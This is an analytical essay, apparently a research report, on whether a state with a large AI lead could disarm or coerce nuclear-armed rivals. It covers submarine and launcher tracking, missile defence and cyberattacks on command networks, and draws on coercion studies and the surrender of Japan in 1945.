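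Water makes it much harder to detect submarines from satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that radar gets almost no return from anything submerged and that sunlight fades rapidly from a depth of 30 to 35 metres. Pimpale's satellites avoid part of this problem, because wakes are on the surface and lidar supplies its own light. But wakes are detectable only in certain conditions, and lidar needs clear weather. Pimpale also accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow it from there.

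A more exotic way to find submarines would be to detect the antineutrinos that a running reactor emits. These particles pass through water almost unimpeded, but they are hard to detect because they pass through detectors almost as easily. According to the 2026 paper, an earlier study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, was "rather negative" about using them to find submarines in the open ocean. The paper reexamines the idea because detectors have improved.

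*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, presents a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level it would have reached without AI's help by the time that submarine retired. The paper stresses that nobody can yet estimate how much AI will speed up such research. The same acceleration could also produce quieter submarines and better decoys.

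By Pimpale's account, the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. The Soviet Union built quieter ones and kept many of them in defended waters near its own coast. A state worried about AI could take similar measures, such as broadcasting recordings of submarines underwater or sending out drones that imitate them. Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, repeats a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where foreign submarine hunters could not follow.

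### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry some of their missiles on trucks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI might be able to pinpoint all of them. AI is better suited to this task than to hunting submarines because it largely involves recognising patterns in images. Winter-Levy notes that American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than human analysts can study, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers pictures for training a model.

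The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have long argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending and repeated the warning 17 years later. No state attempted a disarming strike in that time, but this shows only that leaders did not think it worth the risk. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green accepted that reliable tracking could undermine confidence in mobile missiles, but thought it far from clear that AI would improve tracking enough.

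The 1991 Gulf War shows how difficult it can be to find mobile missile launchers, even for a side that Aschenbrenner estimates was decades ahead in technology. Coalition aircraft spent weeks searching for Iraq's Scud launchers, but the US Air Force's survey of the war found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed even one, partly because Iraq used convincing decoys. Sensors are much better now, and AI can search their images far faster, but Russia and China can hide their launchers across much larger territories.

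Many of the countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani suggests netting over roads, dummy launchers, and moving at night or under cloud, although radar satellites can image through darkness and cloud. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down some of the satellites. Faster trucks help too, because a launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area up to four times as large by the time a weapon arrives. The searcher can shrink that area again by looking more often, so the outcome depends on which side adapts faster.

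AI may help deception as much as it helps detection. Geist and Blumenthal argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that deception could be AI's "killer app". An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes hypothetical deceptions, including fake images inserted into satellite feeds and deepfakes of officers in the nuclear chain of command. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception.

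### Blocking the order to fire

An attacker that could not find every weapon might try to stop anyone from firing the ones it missed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think cyberattacks are probably the most plausible way to do this. Leaders can shelter in bunkers 700 metres underground, but they still need networks to reach their forces. According to the Modern War Institute, the American command network has more than 250 systems on land, underwater, in the air and in space. Some may well have flaws that AI could find.

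Completely disabling an arsenal by hacking is much harder. Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons themselves are old technology and not connected to a network. Fearon recommends isolating the control systems more rigorously and protecting radio messages with printed tables of random codes. If the codes are truly random, stay secret and are never reused, even a superintelligence could not decipher the messages, though it could still jam them.

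Delay is a more realistic aim. An attack that shut down the network for a few hours might give the attacker time to find some of the remaining launchers, and it could also make leaders doubt what they were seeing. In a KBIA interview, *A new book asks if AI can cause...* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist said that some nuclear wars may be winnable, but only against "an adversary that is willing to let you win". His example was a president who takes a real attack for a false alarm and waits too long to respond. Fake or contradictory warnings, which Pimpale thinks AI could help create, would make that mistake more likely.

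States already have ways of retaliating after losing their leaders. British prime ministers leave submarine commanders written instructions for what to do if the government no longer exists. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system that passes launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Goldstein and Salib think more states might build "dead hand" systems, which would fire unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals.

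These arrangements require very little advanced technology, so a lagging state could adopt them even without good AI. The attacker also cannot rehearse against them, since testing malware on a rival's nuclear network could start a war. But the arrangements make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Pimpale considers missile defence essential to a viable first strike, because some of the rival's weapons would almost certainly survive the attack. Current defences are far too small. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and he puts each one's chance of hitting its target at 55 per cent. If it fired four at every incoming missile, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one, assuming that the misses were independent and the enemy used no decoys, but it would run out of interceptors after 11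 missiles.

Building more interceptors has always been a losing strategy because each one costs more than the missile it is meant to stop. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. He thinks AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork. If an interceptor cost only $100,000, the leading state could build interceptors faster than its rival could afford to build missiles.

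His own evidence supports a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made both free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The interceptor in his example would need to become ten times cheaper to match the cost of the missile, and a hundred times cheaper to reach $100,000. He also expects AI to reduce production costs, and he expects larger savings on military equipment because it involves extra paperwork and its workers need security clearances. Mass production would also help. A tenfold fall is therefore possible, but it depends on cheaper manufacturing as well as savings on research and administration.

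*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay published on an online forum, explains that interceptors in space are especially expensive because satellites keep moving, so the defender has to spread them around the whole planet to have a few in the right place. Their advantage is that they can hit a rocket soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. The essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably. Pimpale envisages a constellation of about 100,000. If the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles, that would be enough for about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one place, but for far fewer modern missiles, which accelerate faster. Such a constellation might stop what remained of an arsenal after a very successful first strike, but not an intact arsenal.

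Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances, and Fearon links this work partly to Russian worries about American missile defence. He also suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance. He reasons that if traffickers can bring in huge quantities of drugs despite efforts to stop them, a government could probably bring in a few bombs.

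### What no intelligence could do

Debates about superintelligence and nuclear weapons can easily become unfalsifiable. If someone suggests disconnecting a command system from the internet, someone else can reply that the AI would blackmail or brainwash the system's operators. Fearon admits that he has no good answer to AI that can control minds, but he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in that case. For AI that can't control minds, he looks for limits that would apply to any intelligence.

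One defense is randomness, which Weisiger also counts on in battle. A submarine captain could choose a course by rolling dice, and no adversary, however intelligent, could predict it. But randomness wouldn't stop a sensor from detecting the submarine directly.

Fearon also argues that a disarming strike would be complex and impossible to test fully. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work almost perfectly, at the same time and on the first attempt. AI could simulate the strike many times, but each simulation would rest on assumptions about an enemy that is trying to mislead the attacker. Fearon doesn't see how the attacker could reliably estimate its chance of success, and without such an estimate it could not tell whether it had reached the 99.965 per cent in the table.

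The leading state could test parts of the system in peacetime. It could check whether its sensors found its own submarines, and whether a foreign submarine returned to port when its tracking data predicted. Years of correct predictions would be real evidence that the tracking worked, but they would not show whether the rival had weapons the leading state had never detected, or how the rival would behave in a crisis.

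Geist makes a related argument from computer science in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Lin's (2025) review of the book divides the argument into two parts. The first is that sensors can be wrong and enemies can plant false information. An analyst needs a theory of which data to distrust, but can't get that theory from the same doubtful data. Geist told KBIA that you can't make up for missing knowledge "just by buying a bigger computer".

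Second, even good data can become too difficult to interpret. Suppose satellites spot 300 objects, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are 2^300 possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Another satellite pass could eliminate many of them, but it would also produce more data to reconcile. Geist argues that the computation needed can grow faster than anyone can add computers.

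Lin explains that this argument has limits. It applies to the worst possible case, and a real battlefield may be easier. A program can also look for an approximate answer, which often takes far less computation than examining every combination. The board game Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, yet AI programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. But Go players can see the whole board, and a program that loses one game in a hundred is still excellent. The attacker in the table would lose cities at that failure rate. Geist's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could guarantee success, but it doesn't prove that a particular arsenal is safe.

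Winter-Levy and Lalwani focus more on the leader who would have to order the strike. Lalwani asks how a US president would react if an AI system reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to believe that the system had overcome every countermeasure, and then launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis. Most presidents would probably refuse. This argument is weaker for a leader who already expects a nuclear war, because waiting would also seem dangerous.

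### What speed and combined methods could change

An attacker that combines a first strike with missile defence doesn't need either to be perfect. If it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 targets, and each target has one missile, its chance of escaping retaliation is 5 per cent. Adding defences that stop 90 per cent of the missiles launched by the survivors raises that to 74 per cent, because each target then has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a missile through. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that a first strike or a missile defence would succeed alone, but considers the combination plausible.

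Submarines are the main weakness in this reasoning. If one survives with 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, 2 get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them is 13 per cent. Interceptors that hit the missiles before they released their warheads would do better, but the attacker would not know where the submarine would fire from.

A better reply to the sceptics is that AI could advance faster than a state can protect its arsenal. Most of the countermeasures described above exist only as ideas, and a state has to notice the danger, agree on a response and build it. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could reach a first-strike capability in two to five years. He expects the leading country to keep overcoming its rival's countermeasures faster than the rival can devise them. Winter-Levy agrees that if AI advances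 faster than states can adapt, there could be periods in which a previously safe arsenal is vulnerable.

How long a rival is exposed depends on when it reacts. Suppose the leading state takes three years to build its satellites and interceptors, and the rival needs two years to respond. If the rival notices after one year, it is ready just in time. If it notices after two, it is exposed for one year. Some preparations would be easy to miss, since an intelligence agency can start using better AI to analyse its images without launching anything new. Putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be very visible, although a government might try to disguise them.

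Pimpale thinks the most feasible attack is one without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most of their submarines in port. A worried state could send more of them out in days or weeks, without waiting for new technology. That would restore much of the uncertainty, but only for a while, because crews need rest and submarines need maintenance. Other governments might also think the state was preparing to attack. Sending more out would help less if the leading state could already track submarines and launchers on the move.

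Secrecy creates a problem for a state that wants a surrender instead of a war. Pimpale notes that a state that hides its preparations for a strike gives its rival less chance to respond, but would then have to launch the strike. Revealing them might persuade the rival to surrender, but would also show it what to counter. The state would therefore have to reveal enough to be believed, but not enough to help the rival protect its deterrent.

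A state's lead might not last long enough for it to destroy or disable a rival's deterrent. According to the Modern War Institute article, decisive leads in finding hidden weapons will probably be short-lived and hard to recognise at the time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AGI might in some ways make nuclear weapons more likely to survive an attack. It adds that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

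### Russia, China and smaller arsenals

Russia would be a harder target than China if the attack came soon, because it has many more warheads and spreads them across silos, trucks, submarines and bombers. Its position could get worse with time because it has no strong AI industry. Pimpale expects Russia's armed forces to rely on open-weight models several years behind the best ones, since Russia could not trust another country's closed systems. Russia could still build decoys and send more submarines to sea, but it would struggle to keep up if the leading state used AI to find a way around each new measure.

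China has a smaller arsenal, with about 600 warheads according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, but it also has advanced AI and more factories than any other country. The essay concludes that an American lead would probably not be enough to disarm China. China could use AI to improve its own defences, and each improvement would give it more time to make the next. The number of targets is also likely to grow. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all modernising their arsenals and seeking to deploy more strategic weapons.

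Smaller arsenals are much more vulnerable. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 10 targets, there is a 90 per cent chance that none survives. Against 300 targets, the attacker would need a 99.965 per cent chance of destroying each to achieve the same result. A missile defence would also have fewer missiles to stop. North Korea is probably the most vulnerable because it has a small arsenal, no proven missile submarine force and little industry with which to build countermeasures. Britain and France also have relatively small arsenals, but they are harder to disarm because the attacker would have to find at least one submarine from each country in the open ocean.

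The leading state would have to disarm several countries to dominate everyone. For the United States, these would include at least Russia, China and North Korea. For China, they would include the United States and probably Britain and France. If the leading state had an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each of three arsenals, its chance of disabling all three would be only 73 per cent. The attacks would also have to be simultaneous, since the first would put every other nuclear power on alert.

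## How much can a stronger state extract from a rival that can still retaliate?

Suppose the rival still has enough working missiles to destroy a dozen of the leading state's cities. The rival can refuse whatever the leading state demands, and the result depends largely on how badly each side wants the thing in dispute and how much danger it will accept to get it.

### Why compelling is harder than deterring

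A state's threat to fight for its survival needs little to make it believable. Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had first calculated whether fighting was worthwhile. Britain could, however, have chosen not to go to war over Poland. A lagging state that threatens to retaliate if someone tries to abolish it is in Churchill's position, but a leading state that threatens war to extract a concession has to convince others that it would choose to fight.

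Schelling also thought that timing favours the state that deters. It can set up its threat and wait for years, since the other side has to make the first move. A state that compels has to set a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall. If the target hasn't complied by then, the compelling state must carry out its threat or back down. Between nuclear powers, the compelling state therefore has to take the step that could start the war.

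Giving in to a compellent threat is also more humiliating than giving in to a deterrent one. A leader who doesn't attack can say he never meant to, but one who shuts down his country's AI projects a week after an ultimatum has obviously obeyed.

The target also needs some reason to believe that obeying will spare it from punishment. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if it implies a promise not to shoot someone who stops, and a demand for unconditional surrender by definition includes no such promise. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power worsens this problem because it makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. The evidence comes from a survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China, so it is a better guide to public opinion than to how leaders behave.

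### Bidding with the risk of nuclear war

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional conflicts between major powers to wrestling matches and nuclear crises to auctions. A strong wrestler can throw a weaker one even if he hardly cares about winning. At an auction the prize goes to the highest bidder, and in a nuclear crisis each government's bid is the risk of nuclear war it will accept. A government can raise its bid by putting its missiles on alert or, at worst, by exploding a single weapon as a warning. It can keep bidding even after losing on the battlefield, as long as its missiles still work. The comparison isn't exact, because only the winner pays at an ordinary auction, whereas a nuclear war would hurt both sides.

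Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half as many people as South Korea and 7 per cent as many as the United States. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times larger than North Korea's. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today the United States cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks that Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than any of his enemies care about removing him. But nuclear weapons don't fully explain North Korea's survival, since it lasted half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, helped by an alliance with China and by artillery within range of Seoul.

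A simple model shows how the risk of war each side will accept depends on the demand. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If the leading state gains G when its rival gives in, pressing the demand is worthwhile only while the risk of war is below G/(G + 100). If the rival would lose L by giving in, resisting is worthwhile while the risk is below L/100. The values in the table are invented.

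| Demand | Gain to leading state | Cost to rival of giving in | Most risk the leading state will run | Most risk the rival will run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disputed island | 1 | 2 | 1% | 2% |
| Limits on AI | 10 | 30 | 9% | 30% |
| Surrender | 20 | 80 | 17% | 80% |

The leading state gives up first in every row, but it could win the island if it valued the island more than its rival did. Surrender is harder to win. As the demand grows, conceding becomes almost as bad for the rival as a nuclear war, because leaders who would lose their country, and perhaps their lives, have little left to protect. The leading state is already rich and fairly safe, so it usually has less to gain than its rival has to lose.

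This could change if the leading state were frightened too. A government that expected its rival to destroy it with a superintelligence might value the rival's surrender at 100 and accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. The leading state could also accept more risk if it expected less damage. If a partly successful first strike and missile defences cut its losses from 100 to 20, it would accept a 50 per cent risk to obtain a surrender worth 20. Its losses would have to fall to 5 before it matched the rival's 80 per cent. Even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the rival's warheads would probably not reduce them that far.

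In a comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author adds that automation could make a state less sensitive to damage. A government whose factories run without people would depend less on its citizens and might be more willing to put them at risk. The author expects this to encourage nuclear brinkmanship more than deliberate nuclear war.

### The record of coercive threats

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons make threats more effective. They examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. Counting each threatening state separately, nuclear-armed states made 49 of the 242 threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not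 have to use force.

Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and non-nuclear challengers 32 per cent. Against targets without nuclear weapons, the nuclear-armed challengers' success rate was only 16 per cent. After controlling for conventional strength, the importance of the issue and the history between the two states, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. The result was the same under looser definitions of success that permitted partial compliance or a few deaths.

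Most of these targets couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats since 1945, only four had a nuclear-armed target: three Soviet threats to China and an Indian threat to Pakistan. Iran had no nuclear weapons when it kept its American hostages in 1979, although it would have lost little by releasing them.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are bad at getting what coercers usually want. A bomb can destroy a port but can't capture it, and few disputes matter enough to make an attacker's nuclear threat believable. They found little sign of another explanation, that nuclear states only make threats when the stakes are high and the target is especially stubborn. Only 51 per cent of the demands by nuclear states concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent of those by other states. The point about capture doesn't carry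 over neatly to AI, because drones and robots could capture a port. A leading state might therefore do better than past nuclear powers, at least over things that its rival would not start a nuclear war to keep.

Success rates can also understate the value of strength. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. If both succeed half the time, the strong states gain three times as much. A leading state could therefore get more from its rivals than it would without its lead, even if they refused most of its demands.

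Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, used different data and reached a different conclusion. He studied 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. In his theory, the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run a greater risk of one, much as in the model above.

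His data have two weaknesses. First, by Sechser and Fuhrmann's account, about 85 per cent of the crises in the database he uses contain no coercive threat. For example, it records the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. Second, a state counts as superior if it has just one more warhead than its rival.

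The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023) describes how Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin dealt with the second problem by reanalysing data from the same source using every possible threshold for superiority. Having any lead at all appeared to help, as Kroenig had found, but the advantage disappeared in crises where one side had at least twice as many weapons as the other. When the gap was at least eighteenfold, the weaker state deterred its opponent 82 per cent of the time. When it was fiftyfold, the stronger state always failed, though there are very few cases at that extreme. Fanlo and Sukin's explanation is that weaker states are often more determined because their survival is at stake, which fits Fearon's auction.

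All these studies include crises in which nobody mentioned nuclear weapons. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) looked only for cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use nuclear weapons. It found ten.

| Year | Threat | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States to Japan | Surrender | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union to Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | They left, probably for other reasons |
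| 1958 | Soviet Union to Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union to Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1962 | United States to Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Success, with concessions on both sides |
| 1969 | Soviet Union to China, twice | Return to border talks | Failure, then success |
| 1969 | United States to Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Failure |
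| 1973 | United States to Egypt | Withdraw a request for foreign troops | Egypt agreed, probably for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorist groups | Failure |

Only two of the three successes were against a target with nuclear weapons, and neither target had to give up anything close to its independence. China agreed to negotiate. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, but the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. A demand for unconditional surrender would present the choice that President Kennedy warned against in a 1963 speech, quoted in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026). He said that nuclear powers must avoid giving an adversary "a choice of either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war".

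Downes and Glaser also argue that nuclear threats are more likely to work when they come as a surprise. States usually consider an opponent's weapons before entering a dispute, so those that stay in have already decided that the risk is worth taking. But Japan didn't know that the atomic bomb existed, and Khrushchev had expected to get his missiles into Cuba unnoticed. An AI breakthrough could produce a similar shock if the rival had entered the dispute without allowing for it. By their reasoning, though, the surprise would matter much less if both sides could already destroy whatever the other valued most. It might then show how determined the leading state was, without making that state any safer from retaliation.

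### Why weak states refuse

In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), political scientist Todd Sechser gives another reason why strength can make it harder to win concessions. Giving in damages the target's reputation, which encourages others to make demands too. A challenger could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong challengers find it harder to judge how much this damage matters to the target, so they are more likely to offer too little.

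Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examined more than 200 threats and found that states give in more readily when they don't expect further demands. This works against a state with a growing lead in AI, because its rival has good reason to expect more demands.

The leading state could make a smaller demand and let the rival's leader save face. Haun, in *Coercion, Survival, and War*, recommends this for American dealings with weak states, and concludes that there are clear limits to what coercion can obtain. He also suggests that a powerful state may make demands it expects the target to reject, to justify a war it already wants. An ultimatum demanding surrender might therefore be a pretext for war rather than a serious attempt to avoid it.

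### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest historical parallel to a lead in superintelligence is the American atomic monopoly, which ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States also had an economy several times the size of the Soviet one. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Moscow more cooperative over Eastern Europe. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement.

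The United States got little more from Moscow over the next four years. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946 after diplomatic pressure and an Iranian offer of an oil concession. President Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan that year, and Communists took over Czechoslovakia in 1948. When Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, although none could carry atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. Downes and Glaser count the Berlin case as deterrence because the United States was protecting a position it already held.

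Washington never issued an ultimatum partly because its arsenal was small. It had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 a year later and 13 in 1947, and specialists needed about two days to assemble one. The stockpile rose to 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but concluded that this alone would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate against America's allies even before it had an atomic bomb.

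American leaders were also reluctant to start another war. Winter-Levy says they doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack and didn't want the world to see them as the aggressor. The country had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years. American leaders also thought they had time, because their intelligence agencies considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

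The US nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that an AI ultimatum would fail, because the United States never issued an ultimatum and its bombs could not have disarmed or conquered the Soviet Union. A state that had automated its arms industry might have far more military power than 50 hard-to-deliver bombs provided. It might also know that its lead would last only months, and feel more pressure to use it. But an AI ultimatum would be harder to enforce in one respect, because the rival would have its own nuclear weapons and could retaliate directly against the leading state.

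### Many small demands

The leading state could make its demands gradually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes "salami-slicing", in which a state builds up its economic and military advantage and uses it to win one limited concession after another. In the essay's example, the United States uses AI to gain a huge conventional advantage around Taiwan, then uses propaganda to convince Chinese elites that a war would end in an embarrassing defeat. Meanwhile, it uses deniable automated attacks to slow China's industry and military research. China never receives a demand that obviously justifies a nuclear response.

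States have made limited gains against nuclear powers before. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Egypt. Britain had nuclear weapons, but they were useless against financial pressure from an ally, and it gave in. From 2013, China built artificial islands in disputed parts of the South China Sea, and the United States did not go to war over any of them. Once the islands were built, the United States would have had to compel China to leave, while China only had to deter an attack. A leading state could do the same by taking something first and leaving its rival to decide whether to fight for it.

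This approach is most likely to work when the dispute is over something the rival can do without, such as influence in a third country, a share of a market or a remote piece of territory. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield could seize marginal territory, in some cases even from a nuclear power. The outcome would depend on how much each side cared about the territory.

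Taking away a state's independence by the same method would be much harder. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says this could happen to Russia and the smaller nuclear powers if other economies grew explosively and left theirs behind. It cites the Soviet Union, whose collapse it attributes partly to the cost of competing with a richer rival. But the Soviet Union lasted more than four decades after the Second World War, its own leaders' reforms did much to bring it down, and it did not collapse by giving in to a rival's demands. The essay also mentions China's control of North Korea's coal and food imports, but that control has not persuaded North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Economic dependence gives a stronger state influence over many policies, but it has not been enough to make a regime give up what it thinks it needs to survive.

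The plan also relies on persuading elites that each concession is sensible. According to the essay, superhuman AI would probably be very persuasive to people without their own AI. It is less certain to persuade leaders with trustworthy AI advisers, because those advisers could point out flaws in its arguments and would often have the truth on their side. China could build such advisers itself, but Russia might have to make do with weaker ones.

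### Which demand would be one too many

The leading state can't know in advance which demand will trigger escalation, because the rival's leader may not decide until the moment comes. Schelling noted that states sometimes bluff and sometimes make sincere threats but change their minds when they have to act. The rival's leader may be wrong about what he will tolerate. He also has good reason to understate it, since a leading state that knew his real limit could take everything up to it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that the decision may depend on domestic politics or personal honour, so a leader could put up with serious losses and then react violently to a minor insult. It suggests the leading state would need AI that could accurately simulate or manipulate foreign leaders. Even a very good simulation would struggle to predict the decision without information about the private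 conversations and moods that shaped it.

Small risks also add up. If each demand has an independent 3 per cent chance of causing nuclear escalation, the chance that at least one of twenty demands does so is 46 per cent (1 minus 0.97 to the power of 20). The risk from each demand could fall if earlier concessions left the rival less able to resist, or rise as the rival ran out of things it was willing to lose.

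A rival that sees the pattern may resist before the twentieth demand. In the model above, a disputed island is worth only 2 to it, so it will run only a 2 per cent risk to keep it. If it believes that giving up the island is the first step towards surrender, it is defending something worth 80, so it will run a much higher risk. The leading state would have to convince its rival that each demand was the last, which gets harder with every new demand.

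Even two cautious governments can lose control of a crisis. In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo after American ships dropped practice depth charges around him, until another officer talked him out of it. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew this was happening. Preble and Ruiz argue that theories of nuclear superiority leave out this kind of chance event because they treat each crisis as a data point.

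### What to do with a one-year lead

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks people who favour racing China what they would do after winning. Suppose the United States builds AGI and has millions of AI workers, while China is alarmed and a year behind. Some of the options Gwern lists are to hack China's AI projects, persuade the United Nations to approve air strikes on them, sell or share the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. Gwern doesn't consider asking the AI for a better idea to be a plan, since the AI might only recommend something the government had already refused to do.

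Gwern compares this with the mathematician John von Neumann's advice to attack the Soviet Union while only America had nuclear weapons. An attack might have preserved the monopoly, but Washington was never going to launch one. It might also reject any option drastic enough to make a one-year lead in AI permanent. Sharing the technology or enjoying the growth would be easier to choose, but China would catch up.

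Salami-slicing, or making a series of small demands instead of one large one, needs enough time between demands for each concession to seem minor and for the rival to get used to it. Twenty demands in a year would mean a new one about every 18 days. The rival would probably recognise the series as a single ultimatum while it still had missiles to retaliate with.

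## When do governments surrender, and what would make a leader do so here?

Once the leading state makes its demand, a few people in the rival's capital have to decide whether to obey, probably in a hurry and with poor information. Governments have faced that choice before, and some have submitted with almost no fighting. But none of the governments in the cases below had nuclear weapons. A government that has them can do far more damage if it refuses, so these cases probably make submission look easier than it would be for Russia or China.

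### Japan in 1945

By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy, American submarines and mines had cut off most of its imports, and bombers had burned large parts of about sixty cities. On 8 June its government still resolved to fight to the end, but it reduced its war aims to defending the home islands and preserving the "national polity", which above all meant the emperor's position. According to Shoji, in *Japanese Termination of the Pacific War*, members of the cabinet saw this as a way out, because a peace that kept the emperor would now count as success. The army wanted to win a great battle against the invaders first. Engelsberg Ideas' *How wars end* recounts that Emperor Hirohito had also been waiting for a victory before opening talks. Major decisions needed the agreement of all six members of an inner cabinet, and according to American Heritage only one of the six was a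 civilian.

The Allies issued their terms at Potsdam on 26 July. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. Early on 9 August the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria, and later that morning, while the six men were meeting, the United States bombed Nagasaki. Three of them would accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his position. The other three also wanted to limit the occupation, disarm their own troops and try their own war criminals. None of the six proposed surrendering unconditionally. Hirohito broke the tie that night in favour of the single condition, and had to intervene again on 14 August. A group of army officers then attempted a coup to stop the surrender, but it failed within hours.

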